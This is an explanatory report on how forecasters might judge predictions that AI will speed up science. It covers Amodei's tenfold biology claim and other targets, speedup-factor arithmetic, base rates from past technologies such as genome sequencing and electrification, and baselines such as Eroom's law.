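# Base rates and forecasting methods for judging predictions that AI will accelerate science

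## The claim that AI will compress decades of science into years

The acceleration thesis is the prediction that artificial intelligence (AI) will multiply the rate of scientific progress within five to ten years of a stated starting point. Heads of AI companies, philosophers and the United States government have made versions of this prediction since 2024. These range from a doubling of research productivity to a century of progress in biology in less than a decade.

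The prediction is hard to test before its period ends because cures and longer lives come last, years after the laboratory work behind them. A forecaster in the third or fourth year has to rely on earlier, weaker signs. How informative those signs are depends on exactly what people have predicted and for when.

### Amodei's prediction

The most detailed version comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) predicted that AI would let biology and medicine make in 5 to 10 years the progress that human biologists would otherwise have made in 50 to 100. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". The 5 to 10 years start when what he calls "powerful AI" arrives, not when the essay was published in October 2024.

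Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, enough to prove unsolved theorems and write difficult software from scratch. It can use every interface available to a remote worker, so it can order materials or direct an experiment. It works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. It has no body, but it can control laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owners can run millions of copies, each working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. Amodei calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

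Amodei bases his case for a large speedup on his estimate that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things. His examples include CRISPR, a technique for editing genes, and CAR-T, a therapy that reprograms immune cells to attack a cancer. The same few researchers tend to make such discoveries repeatedly, which suggests to Amodei that skill matters more than random search. Many of the discoveries also came late. Biologists had known CRISPR since the 1980s as part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. Since most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, a large number of AI systems working as researchers could pursue many at once. Amodei guesses that powerful AI could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold.

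Inferring ten times the progress from ten times the discoveries requires assuming that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from those discoveries. Amodei mostly asserts this rather than arguing for it. If the big discoveries instead account for half of all progress, and the other half continues at its old pace, then a tenfold rise in discoveries gives only 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times the old rate of progress.

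The essay also has a list of what the compressed century might bring in physical health:

- reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease
- reductions of 95% or more in both cancer deaths and new cancer cases
- prevention of most genetic disease, and cures for most of it in people already born
- prevention of Alzheimer's disease
- better treatment for most other ailments, such as diabetes and heart disease
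- control over weight, appearance and reproduction
- a doubling of the human lifespan, to about 150 years

Amodei puts the whole list 7 to 12 years after he was writing, or 2031 to 2036, if AI develops on what he describes as an aggressive timeline. He expects cures or very effective treatments for most mental illnesses, also within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI.

He hedges his predictions heavily. The essay describes a world in which "everything goes right", and he expects the list to prove wrong in its details. He adds that even if scientists did double the human lifespan in the window, people might not know it yet. A forecaster should accept these hedges, which mean that one disease that resists treatment would not refute the thesis and that the lifespan item can't be used to score it by 2036.

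### The speedup factor

To compare this with other predictions it helps to have a single number. The speedup factor is the number of years of progress at the old rate that science achieves per calendar year:

speedup factor = years of progress at the old rate ÷ calendar years taken

Amodei's ranges of 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years imply a speedup of between 5 times (50 ÷ 10) and 20 times (100 ÷ 5). His own figure of 10 comes from dividing 50 by 5 or 100 by 10.

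Individual items on Amodei's list can imply quite different speedup factors. For cancer, he notes that death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for the last few decades and infers that human science alone would eliminate most cancer this century. At that pace, death rates would fall by 87% in a century, but a 95% cut would take about 148 years (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98). Achieving that cut in ten years would require a speedup factor of about 15, and achieving it in five would require about 30. The cancer prediction is therefore bolder than the headline claim, and it could fail even if biology moved ten times faster.

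The acceleration factor also doesn't have to stay constant throughout the period. Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, a factor of at least 100, but is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, which is also a factor of 100. These views are consistent because he expects an unavoidable delay while researchers build equipment and run experiments that they can only do in sequence. After that, very many projects could advance in parallel. If the delay lasted three years, a century of progress in ten years would mean a nearly normal pace for those three years and then about 14 times that pace for the remaining seven. A slow start would therefore be weak evidence against the thesis.

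### When the clock starts

The clock start is the date the five-to-ten-year window begins. Amodei's window ends between 2031 and 2036 if powerful AI arrives in 2026, and between 2033 and 2038 if it arrives in 2028.

Amodei's estimates of when powerful AI will arrive have moved a little. In 2024 he thought it could come as early as 2026, or take much longer. In January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) repeated his definition of powerful AI and put it as little as one to two years away, but possibly considerably further. That June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* called it likely if trends in AI held for "only a year or two longer", which points to 2027 or 2028. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI developers to slow down for the sake of safety. If they do, powerful AI will arrive later still.

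The prediction is sometimes made without the condition that powerful AI arrives first. In September 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", without mentioning powerful AI. That window ends between 2031 and 2036, as it did in the 2024 essay. But the expected arrival of powerful AI has slipped by a year or two, so Amodei either now allows less time for the biology or no longer counts from powerful AI.

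In November, Dario Amodei made a prediction to prospective investors in a video for Anthropic's stock market listing. According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026), he said that in less than ten years, four diseases would no longer be major unsolved challenges for medicine. TechSpot's headline, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026), is much stronger. A disease can stop being an unsolved problem and still kill many people, so a forecaster would score the two wordings differently.

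The missing date matters because Amodei's prediction is a conditional forecast, a probability given the assumption that some other event happens. If nobody can say when that event happened, no observation contradicts the forecast. Suppose that by 2038 cancer deaths have fallen only slightly faster than before. A defender can reply that powerful AI, properly defined, did not arrive until 2034, so the window stays open until 2044, and nothing in the wording rules this out. Such disputes are likely because the properties in the definition need not appear together. A model might prove unsolved theorems years before anyone would trust it to run a laboratory for weeks.

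A forecaster can fix this by choosing start dates and sticking to them. The test can be run with the clock starting in 2026 and again with it starting in 2028, with both results reported. Defenders of the claim who prefer another start date can propose it now.

### Other dated targets

There are several competing predictions to Amodei's, and two have firmer dates. In *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), the Department of Energy announced a programme to link the US national laboratories' supercomputers, AI systems and instruments. President Trump had ordered it that day, 24 November 2025. Its goal, far smaller than what Amodei predicts, is to double the "productivity and impact" of American science and engineering within a decade. If the rate of progress doubled on the first day, the decade would hold 20 years of progress, a speedup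 factor of 2. If the rate instead grew steadily by about 7% a year, doubling only at the end, the decade would hold 10 ÷ ln 2 = 14.4 years of progress, a factor of just over 1.4. The department set a clear deadline but named no measure of productivity and no starting value. Research productivity could mean papers per scientist, patents per dollar or many other things.

OpenAI has a target between the two. Its notice for a company talk, *Hybrid Event*, gives the goal as to "compress 25 years of scientific progress into 5", a fivefold speedup. At a conference in February 2026, Kevin Weil, then the company's vice-president for science, spoke of having the science and technology of 2050 in 2030, though he began the sentence with "if" (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI exec envisions 25 years of science in 5*). OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* uses the phrase "decades of scientific progress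 into years", which is too vague to test.

The philosopher Will MacAskill and his co-author Moorhouse made the broadest claim, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think that once AI can substitute for human researchers, all the scientific, intellectual and technological developments we would expect by 2125 at the last century's pace will probably happen within ten years. They argue that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while more computing power and more efficient models could together multiply the number of AI workers about 25-fold each year. Total research effort should then grow far faster once AI's contribution catches up with the human one. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than drug development, where experiments are slow and expensive. Forethought's newsletter summary of the paper dates the start only loosely, describing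 an acceleration that "may well begin before the decade is out".

| Source | Speedup factor | Clock start | End of window | What one could measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei (biology and medicine) | 5 to 20, centred on 10 | Arrival of powerful AI | 2031–2036 or 2033–2038, for a start in 2026 or 2028 | Cancer deaths and cases |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse (all technology) | 10 or more | AI that can replace human researchers | Ten years after the start | Nothing specified |
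| Weil, in Buntz's report (all science) | 5 | About 2025 | 2030 | Nothing specified |
| Department of Energy (American science and engineering) | About 1.4 to 2 | November 2025 | November 2035 | "Productivity", with no measure named |

None of the four predictions is fully measurable as worded, because those with a calendar date give no quantity and Amodei's gives quantities but no date. Even with better wording, nobody could observe "the science of 2050", which means the science that people would have had in 2050 without the AI speedup. Forecasters have to estimate it using a baseline, the path that an indicator would have followed anyway. The cancer prediction comes closest to being testable, because it has a numerical target and a long record from which to estimate the baseline. Amodei also suggests a rougher measure when he asks what "10 CRISPRs and 50 CAR-Ts" would achieve. At his rate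 of one major discovery a year, a normal decade has about ten, and a tenfold speedup would give about a hundred. Even a rough count could distinguish the two if people recognised major discoveries promptly, but they may not, since they took 25 years to recognise CRISPR.

### How forecasters weigh evidence

A forecaster would usually begin by asking how similar predictions have turned out. Suppose someone collects twenty past predictions that a new tool would transform a field of science within ten years, and three came true. The twenty cases are the reference class, and the share that came true, 15%, is the base rate. Starting from that figure, before considering anything special about AI, is called taking the outside view. Amodei's reasoning about skill, parallel work and late discoveries is an inside view because it works from the mechanism by which AI would speed up science. The outside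 view's weakness is that the base rate depends on which cases are chosen. If the list included only tools that most laboratories soon adopted, it might contain six predictions with the same three successes, and the base rate would be 50%.

Evidence from inside the window comes from outcome indicators and leading indicators. An outcome indicator, such as the cancer death rate, measures the final result. A leading indicator, such as the number of new cancer drugs that enter human trials each year, should move before the final result does. The lag between them is the time a discovery takes to have a visible effect on an outcome.

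In medicine, much of the lag comes from clinical trials. In phase 1, researchers give a new lung cancer drug, for example, to a few dozen people to find a safe dose. In phase 2, they give it to perhaps a few hundred patients to see whether tumours respond. In phase 3, they compare it with the standard treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, and regulators then decide whether doctors may prescribe it. Many drugs drop out on the way. Amodei estimates that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European regulatory pipeline. If the clock starts in 2026, a drug moving at that pace must enter the pipeline by 2028 or 2029 to reach patients before the long window closes in 2036. Even one that entered in 2026 would miss the short window, which closes in 2031. Amodei responds that drugs with large effects move much faster; regulators cleared the mRNA COVID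 vaccines in nine months.

Forecasters use odds to work out how much an indicator should change their opinion. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or one chance that the thesis is true for every four that it is false. Suppose a forecaster starts there and then learns that the number of drugs entering phase 1 has doubled in three years. The forecaster judges that this had a 60% chance of happening if the thesis is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 20 = 3. Multiplying the odds by 3 gives 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3 ÷ 7, or about 43%. AI companies will announce breakthroughs whether or not science as a whole is speeding up, so one more announcement has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change the forecast.

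### What "on track" means

A progress score can show whether a prediction is on track only if someone wrote down in advance a dated path to compare it with. AI Progress Tracker's *Machines of Loving Grace Tracker*, a website that scores 18 predictions from Amodei's essay against the news, had an average of 18% on 30 November 2026, 25 months after the essay. Its makers describe the scores as judgments, not measurements, but even if they were exact, what they imply would depend on the expected path. If progress is linear and the predictions should come true 12 years after the essay, 18% is almost exactly on track. If they should come true after 7 years, the average should be 30%, and progress is well behind. If the period starts only when powerful AI arrives, and it has not yet arrived, the expected score is whatever ordinary science would have produced by now.

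The timing of the decline matters as much as its final size. The table below shows the cancer death rate, set to 100 at the clock start, along three illustrative paths: the old decline of 2% a year, a steady fall to Amodei's 95% cut by year ten, and a fall to the same point that begins only after a five-year lag.

| Path | Year 0 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 7 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 94 | 90 | 87 | 82 |
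| Steady fall | 100 | 41 | 22 | 12 | 5 |
| Fall after a lag | 100 | 94 | 90 | 28 | 5 |

A reading of 90 in year five would rule out the steady fall but not the lagged path, which matches the baseline until then. Because trials take so long, the lagged path is also the more plausible way for the thesis to come true, so the death rate cannot show whether the thesis is right during the first half of the window. A believer's view can still be tested in year three, but only if they predict beforehand a number for something that should have changed by then, such as how many new cancer drugs have entered phase 1.

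## What past research technologies did to the pace of discovery

An outside view of whether AI will accelerate science starts with older technologies that people expected to transform research. The estimate depends heavily on which technologies the forecaster includes, so the forecaster needs a selection rule that would produce the same list if applied by someone who did not know how those technologies turned out.

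### Building a reference class

Suppose the prediction is that AI will make medical progress ten times faster. A forecaster could build a reference class for it in five steps:

1. Define the event. Here it could be that, within ten years of laboratories adopting a new tool, patients gained new treatments at ten times the earlier rate.
2. List the cases by a rule that ignores how they turned out. A list of tools that won Nobel Prizes would break this rule, because the prize committee had already picked the successes. A list of every method that one drug-industry journal called revolutionary between 1985 and 2000 would follow it.
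3. Keep the disappointments. Textbooks drop methods that failed, so a list made from memory tends to leave them out.
4. Count the cases and the successes.
5. Adjust for differences between AI and the listed cases, giving a reason and a size for each adjustment.

If one method in 40 succeeded, the base rate would be 2.5%, or odds of 1 to 39. A forecaster who thinks AI helps with more steps of research than those methods did might double the odds to 2 to 39, which is about 5%. Writing the adjustment down lets other people dispute it and keeps the forecaster from counting the same difference again when new evidence comes in.

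Two existing counts give a first idea of how often a technology gets decades ahead of schedule, though they cover technologies in general, not research tools specifically.

### How often technologies jump ahead of their trends

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, studied 38 technological trends in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020). For each trend, the group estimated the past rate of progress, used it to predict the next data point, and calculated how many years early the actual value arrived. The group calls such an early arrival a discontinuity.

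In their example, a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. The extra 200 units are worth 100 years of progress at the old rate, and only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group calls a discontinuity large if it contains at least a century of progress, and robust if the old trend was clear enough that the new point plainly falls outside it. Ten events passed both tests:

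| Event | Year | Measure | Years of progress gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | About 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
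| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Some of these jumps had little practical value. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years as a passenger ship, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable worked for about a month. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the earlier trend in energy per weight, but the researchers found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar. So whether a technology counts as a breakthrough can depend on the measure used.

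Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large and robust discontinuity. AI Impacts treats this as an upper bound because it sought out trends that were likely to jump. Large discontinuities, robust or not, appeared in 11 of the 16 trends that measured a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but in none of the six that came closer to measuring a product's whole purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day. The acceleration thesis concerns purposes, such as curing disease, so these six trends are the better guide, though there are few of them.

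Penicillin shows that a famous advance can leave no jump in the data. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that American deaths from syphilis fell substantially around the time the drug arrived, but that they fell fastest slightly before doctors could plausibly have been using it widely. In patients who took it, penicillin seems to have worked little better than the previous treatment, but it was far less unpleasant, so more people got treated.

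A later review avoided AI Impacts' selection problem by starting from Wikipedia's history of technology, whose editors were not looking for discontinuities. The reviewer read up on 50 technologies from the list and judged that 12, or 24%, had shown a big discontinuity at some point. If only a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, the share falls to 4 in 50, or 8%. Among the technologies that had a discontinuity, the first came on average 88 years after the technology began, or after 1750 for older ones, which is a chance of roughly 1% a year.

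These numbers give the chance that a technology picked at random will jump in a given ten-year window:

chance of a jump within ten years, if the technology ever has one = 1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6%

chance for any technology = 9.6% × 8% to 9.6% × 24% = 0.8% to 2.3%

The estimated chance of a jump is about 1% to 2% per year. This estimate is rough because the reviewer relied mostly on Wikipedia articles and personal judgment. The yearly chance may also not be constant. The average uses 11 waiting times, the shortest of which was 13 years, so none of these technologies jumped in its first decade in this data.

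### Jumps and faster rates

AI Impacts looks for sudden jumps in progress, which are different from a faster rate of progress. If AI made a field progress ten times faster, a measure with one data point a year would gain ten years of progress in the first year, putting it nine years ahead of its earlier trend. AI Impacts ignores jumps of less than ten years, so its method could miss this speedup or find it only where the data points are further apart.

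The study's records of changes in growth rates are closer to what the acceleration thesis predicts. Grace counted 15 of the 38 trends in which the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. Several changes were as large as the one Amodei predicts for biology:

| Measure | Rate before | Rate after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest temperature of superconduction | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year | 14 times |
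| Land speed record | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | 91 times |
| Airspeed record | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | 8 times |
| Brightest artificial light | About 0.5% a year | 90% a year | About 130 times |
| Books produced in western Europe | Doubling every 104 years | Doubling every 43 years | 2.4 times |

Tenfold speedups have precedents, and one of them lasted. The brightness of the brightest artificial light grew by an average of 90% a year for 65 years. But the tenfold cases are all records for a single physical quantity, where one new mechanism, such as the laser or the jet engine, could replace everything before it. Medicine, by contrast, treats thousands of diseases with different causes. The printing press changed a whole industry, but it sped up book production by a factor of only 2.4.

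### Sequencing the human genome

Forecasters have to distinguish how much a research tool speeds up the step it performs from how much it speeds up the final result. The gap between the two is widest for DNA sequencing, which reads the order of the chemical letters in DNA.

The Human Genome Project, an international effort to read all the DNA in a human cell, ran from 1990 to 2003 and cost about $3 billion. When scientists announced a first draft in June 2000, Francis Collins, who led the American public effort, expected genetic diagnosis of diseases within ten years and a complete transformation of treatment in 15 or 20.

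The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that reading one human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022, a fall by a factor of more than 100,000. Over roughly the same period, the average number of new drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration's drug centre rose from about 24 a year (2000 to 2009) to about 43 a year (2013 to 2022). Even if cheaper sequencing caused the whole increase, it less than doubled the rate of approvals.

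Drug approvals don't capture all the benefits of sequencing. Doctors now use it to identify rare inherited diseases and to match some cancer patients with drugs. But after linking a gene to a disease, researchers still have to find out what the gene does, find a molecule that changes its effect, and test that molecule in people. Cheaper sequencing did little to shorten that work. A forecaster in 2010 who used the falling price of sequencing a genome to predict how soon cures would arrive would have been far too optimistic.

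### Making and screening molecules by the thousand

Combinatorial chemistry makes many related molecules at once by joining chemical building blocks in different combinations. High-throughput screening uses robots to test large numbers of molecules for an effect on a disease target. Drug companies adopted both methods in the late 1980s and the 1990s. The two worked well together because screening could test the molecules that combinatorial chemistry produced.

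The Scientist's *The New Medicine Man* compared combinatorial chemistry to PCR, the method of copying DNA that had transformed molecular biology. Patricia Dimond, an editor in the biotechnology trade press, recalls that around 2000 many people believed the combination would fill the companies' pipelines with scores of new drug candidates.

Chemists made molecules faster and more cheaply, but most of the molecules were useless. According to the German chemical society, the Gesellschaft Deutscher Chemiker, chemists at first focused on building huge libraries of compounds quickly, and screening found few active ones. The number of new drugs did not rise as expected, which the society partly blames on an 80% failure rate during the discovery process. Since 2000, chemists have come to value a library's quality over its size.

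A large speedup in one step of research can lead to a much smaller increase in results, as an invented example shows. Suppose a laboratory used to make 1,000 carefully chosen molecules a year, and 1 in 100 was active, giving it 10 starting points for a drug. New equipment lets it make 100,000 a year, but the selection is closer to random and only 1 in 5,000 is active, which gives it 20. The laboratory makes molecules 100 times faster but has only twice as many starting points. If it has the staff to follow up only 12 a year, the number it pursues rises by just a fifth.

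Later steps did lag behind. *Origin and evolution of high throughput screening* reports that screening expanded in 1995 to cover a compound's absorption, breakdown and toxicity. In 1996, the tests for breakdown by liver enzymes and for stability in blood serum handled 90 compounds a week. These tests became a full part of the discovery cycle only by 1999.

The case counts as a disappointment because drug pipelines did not fill as soon as predicted. The cost of developing a new drug also kept rising throughout the period. But not everyone accepts that the investment failed. Patrick McGee, another trade editor, describes an angry dispute between defenders of screening and critics who said that billions of dollars had not produced the promised drugs. The drug chemist Derek Lowe reports that combinatorial chemistry later made a comeback.

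### Factories and the electric motor

Electrification changed production, not research, but economists often use it to explain why a powerful technology can take decades to affect economic statistics. In 1990, the economic historian Paul David compared it to computers. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* repeats some of his figures: in 1900, two decades after the light bulb, only 3% of homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machines.

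Early electric motors brought little benefit because factory owners changed little else. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how a steam engine drove a whole factory through long rotating shafts under the ceiling, with a belt running down to each machine. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. The first owners to electrify, from 1883, replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts. The larger gains came later, when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and alter one department without stopping the others. By 1929, electric motors made up about 78% of the capacity for driving machinery.

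David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that output per unit of labour and capital in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

Devine's table of output per hour of work lets us express this as a speedup factor. With 1879 set to 100, the index stood at 126.8 in 1889, 186.6 in 1919 and 321.5 in 1929. The growth of the 1920s would have taken about 42 years at the pace of the previous three decades:

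ln(321.5 ÷ 186.6) ÷ [ln(186.6 ÷ 126.8) ÷ 30] ≈ 42 years

Forty-two years of progress in ten is a speedup factor of about 4, close to OpenAI's target of 5 for science. But this speedup began 36 years after the first motors. Output per hour grew by about 2.4% a year in the 1880s and by only 1.4% a year in the 1890s, so a ten-year test starting in 1883 would have shown no acceleration, even though a test of the same technology starting in 1919 would have shown a large one.

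Electricity's contribution to the surge is also uncertain. David and Wright attribute a large share of the surge to changes in the labour market. Mass immigration from Europe ended, industrial wages relative to prices rose to 50 to 70% above their level a decade earlier, and employers became more selective and kept workers longer. Ristuccia and Solomou's *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?* compared the United States with Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found no general productivity bonus from electric power.

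The length of the delay is also disputed. David and Wright attribute it partly to owners who would not scrap steam-powered factories that still worked, and partly to electricity prices, which fell substantially only after 1914. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) separated these explanations by looking at counties near hydroelectric plants, where electricity was cheap early. It compared industries that used much energy with industries that used little, both in these counties and in counties further away. Within 70 km of a plant, energy-intensive industries were already pulling ahead in productivity by 1900. When the study compared industries without regard to location, the same data showed long lags. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina from 1905 to 1926, similarly found that factories that electrified became more productive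 than those that did not, and that the delays reflected a lack of power lines and finance.

If Fiszbein and colleagues are right, the long national delay was largely due to waiting for cheap power, and factories that had it adapted quickly. For AI, this suggests looking for early gains in fields that already have the right conditions, such as good data and automated experiments. Those fields could speed up for years while a national or worldwide average stayed flat. Their gains alone would still fall short of the acceleration thesis until those conditions spread to other fields.

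### Choosing between reference classes

AI is a technology, a research tool and probably a general-purpose technology, meaning one used throughout the economy, like steam power. Each description puts it in a different reference class, and the classes give different base rates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem and usually raise it as an objection to frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency in a set of cases. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of it also affect rival views, including the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief. If he is right, forecasters can't avoid the problem by calling their starting figure a personal judgment.

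When a reference class is very small, a forecaster can use Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count so that a few failures with no successes do not produce a probability of zero. The table counts combinatorial chemistry and screening as one case because companies used them together.

| Reference class | Event | Count | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All technologies | A big jump within a given ten years | 4 to 12 of 50 ever jumped, at 1% a year | 1% to 2% |
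| New research tools | Results ten times faster within ten years | 0 of 2 | 1 ÷ 4 = 25% |
| General-purpose technologies (steam, electricity, computers) | Productivity growth ten times faster within ten years | 0 of 3 | 1 ÷ 5 = 20% |
| The same three | Productivity growth four times faster, at any time | 1 of 3 | 2 ÷ 5 = 40% |

The estimates run from 1% to 40%, and much of the spread is unrelated to AI. The 25% for research tools comes almost entirely from the imaginary success the rule adds. If the list had contained 50 tools and still no successes, the same rule would have given 1 ÷ 52, or about 2%. The 40% is for a smaller speedup with no deadline, which is much easier to achieve.

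Which technologies belong in the class is also debatable. David and Wright describe a published list of general-purpose technologies that runs from the waterwheel to lasers and the internet, and they worry that the concept "may be getting out of hand". With 20 technologies on the list and no tenfold success, the estimate would fall from 20% to under 5%. But people call a technology general-purpose only after it has spread, which biases the estimate upward because the class leaves out technologies that looked just as promising but never spread.

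Choosing a reference class requires judgment. A forecaster can report several classes and give more weight to those whose members resemble AI in ways that affect the outcome. The number of research steps a tool speeds up probably matters more than whether it is electronic. By that standard, the class of research tools fits best, but two cases are far too few for a reliable base rate. For now, most of the numerical evidence has to come from the count of all technologies, even though that class fits less well.

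### A tool that does the researcher's thinking

People who expect AI to accelerate science can object that none of these classes contains anything like AI. A sequencing machine reads DNA but does not decide which gene to study. The powerful AI that Amodei describes would choose the question, plan the experiment and interpret the result, and it could then work on whatever step was slowing the field. On this view, sequencing and screening disappointed because each sped up only one step, and the same number of people still had to do the thinking between steps.

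Past disappointments with computers in research show that people overrate new tools, but they are weaker evidence against Amodei's prediction than they seem. In the 1960s, researchers at Stanford began work on DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, as an expert chemist would. In 1981, *Fortune* magazine announced the design of drugs by computer as the next industrial revolution. Neither made chemistry or medicine ten times faster. But those programs did narrow pieces of reasoning, while a system that met Amodei's definition would do nearly all of it, so their record doesn't show what would happen if a tool could replace the researcher.

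Because history is a loose guide here, a better response is to widen the prior, the probabilities a forecaster assigns before looking at the current evidence. In the three cases above, screening left the rate of new drugs roughly unchanged, sequencing came with less than a doubling of approvals, and electrification came with a fourfold speedup in productivity growth, though decades late. Suppose a forecaster therefore takes a doubling as the middle estimate for AI, with a two-in-three chance that the speedup factor lies between 1 and 4. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a scale where each step is a doubling, the chance of a tenfold speedup or more is about 1%.

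Suppose the forecaster takes the objection seriously and, being less sure that old tools are a good guide to AI, doubles the width of the curve. The middle estimate is still a doubling, but the two-in-three range now runs from one half to 8. The chance of at least a fivefold speedup rises from 9% to 25%, and the chance of at least a tenfold speedup rises to about 12%.

A prior between 1% and 12% is therefore defensible for a tenfold speedup in medicine within ten years of the clock starting. The lower end agrees with the count of all technologies. The upper end suits Amodei's version better, because his clock starts only once AI can do the researcher's reasoning. The prior should be lower for a window that starts in 2026 whether or not such AI exists, because the AI may arrive late. Someone who needs a single figure could use 4%, or odds of 1 to 24. Evidence with a combined likelihood ratio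 of 24 would then make the thesis as likely as not.

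## How fast science was moving before, and when a change would show

New evidence should move a forecaster's prior only if it would have been surprising without an AI speedup, so the forecaster needs a baseline rate of progress. Researchers have measured two relevant baselines, one for the whole economy and one for new drugs. In both, research effort grew enormously over several decades while results arrived at roughly the same pace.

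### More researchers for the same progress

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If a technology improves by 4% a year with 1,000 researchers and later by 4% a year with 2,000, research productivity has halved. The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper estimates that research productivity across the American economy has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, or about 5% a year. At that rate, a country has to double its research effort every 14 years to keep growing at the same speed.

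The old pace of progress therefore already depended on rapid growth in research effort. If AI only makes up for a human workforce that has stopped growing, every indicator will stay on its old path, however much of the work AI does. A speedup needs far more effort, especially if each advance makes the next one harder. Chip density doubled about 21 times in the four decades after 1971. At ten times the pace, those doublings would take a little over four years, and research effort would have to rise from 10 to 180 times (10 × 18) its original level in that time. MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate that AI research effort could grow 25-fold a year would be enough if effort were the only constraint.

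The finding depends on counting every doubling as the same amount of progress. Twenty-one doublings multiply transistor density by about two million, so a chip researcher today adds far more transistors per year than one did in 1971. The speedup factor also treats equal percentage gains as equal progress, because "a year of progress at the old rate" usually means a percentage change.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute the explanation that ideas are getting harder to find. They followed the patents of all American firms over 45 years and found that average patents per unit of research input were rising. Firms whose patenting grew faster also had faster growth in output per worker, and that link stayed fairly steady. The growth that patents did not account for declined. Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, since a firm can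 spread one invention over several, so the dispute remains open. Because patents per unit of research input were already rising, a further rise at the same rate would not be a sign of an AI speedup.

### New drugs per dollar

In medicine the decline is called Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards), a name Jack Scannell and colleagues coined in 2012. Scannell's *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* reports that in 1950 a billion dollars of industry research, adjusted for inflation, yielded roughly a hundred times as many new drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as in 2010. Approvals per dollar therefore halved about every nine years.

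Scannell gives two linked reasons. Old drugs become cheap when their patents expire but work as well as before, so a new drug for the same disease has to beat them. This pushes companies towards diseases such as Alzheimer's, where animal and laboratory tests poorly predict what will work in patients. If he is right, success in one disease helps make the next drug more expensive to develop, and drugs that AI helped discover would have the same effect once their patents expired.

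The number of drugs approved each year stayed at around 20 to 30 until about 2010, while spending per drug grew. The speedup factor counts results per calendar year, so approvals per year are the better baseline for the acceleration thesis, and approvals per dollar help explain why that number stayed flat. Suppose AI only stopped the decline in approvals per dollar, and spending kept growing at the 8% a year implied by a hundredfold rise in 60 years. Approvals would then double in nine years, and a decade would produce about 15 years' worth of approvals at the starting rate, a speedup factor of 1.5.

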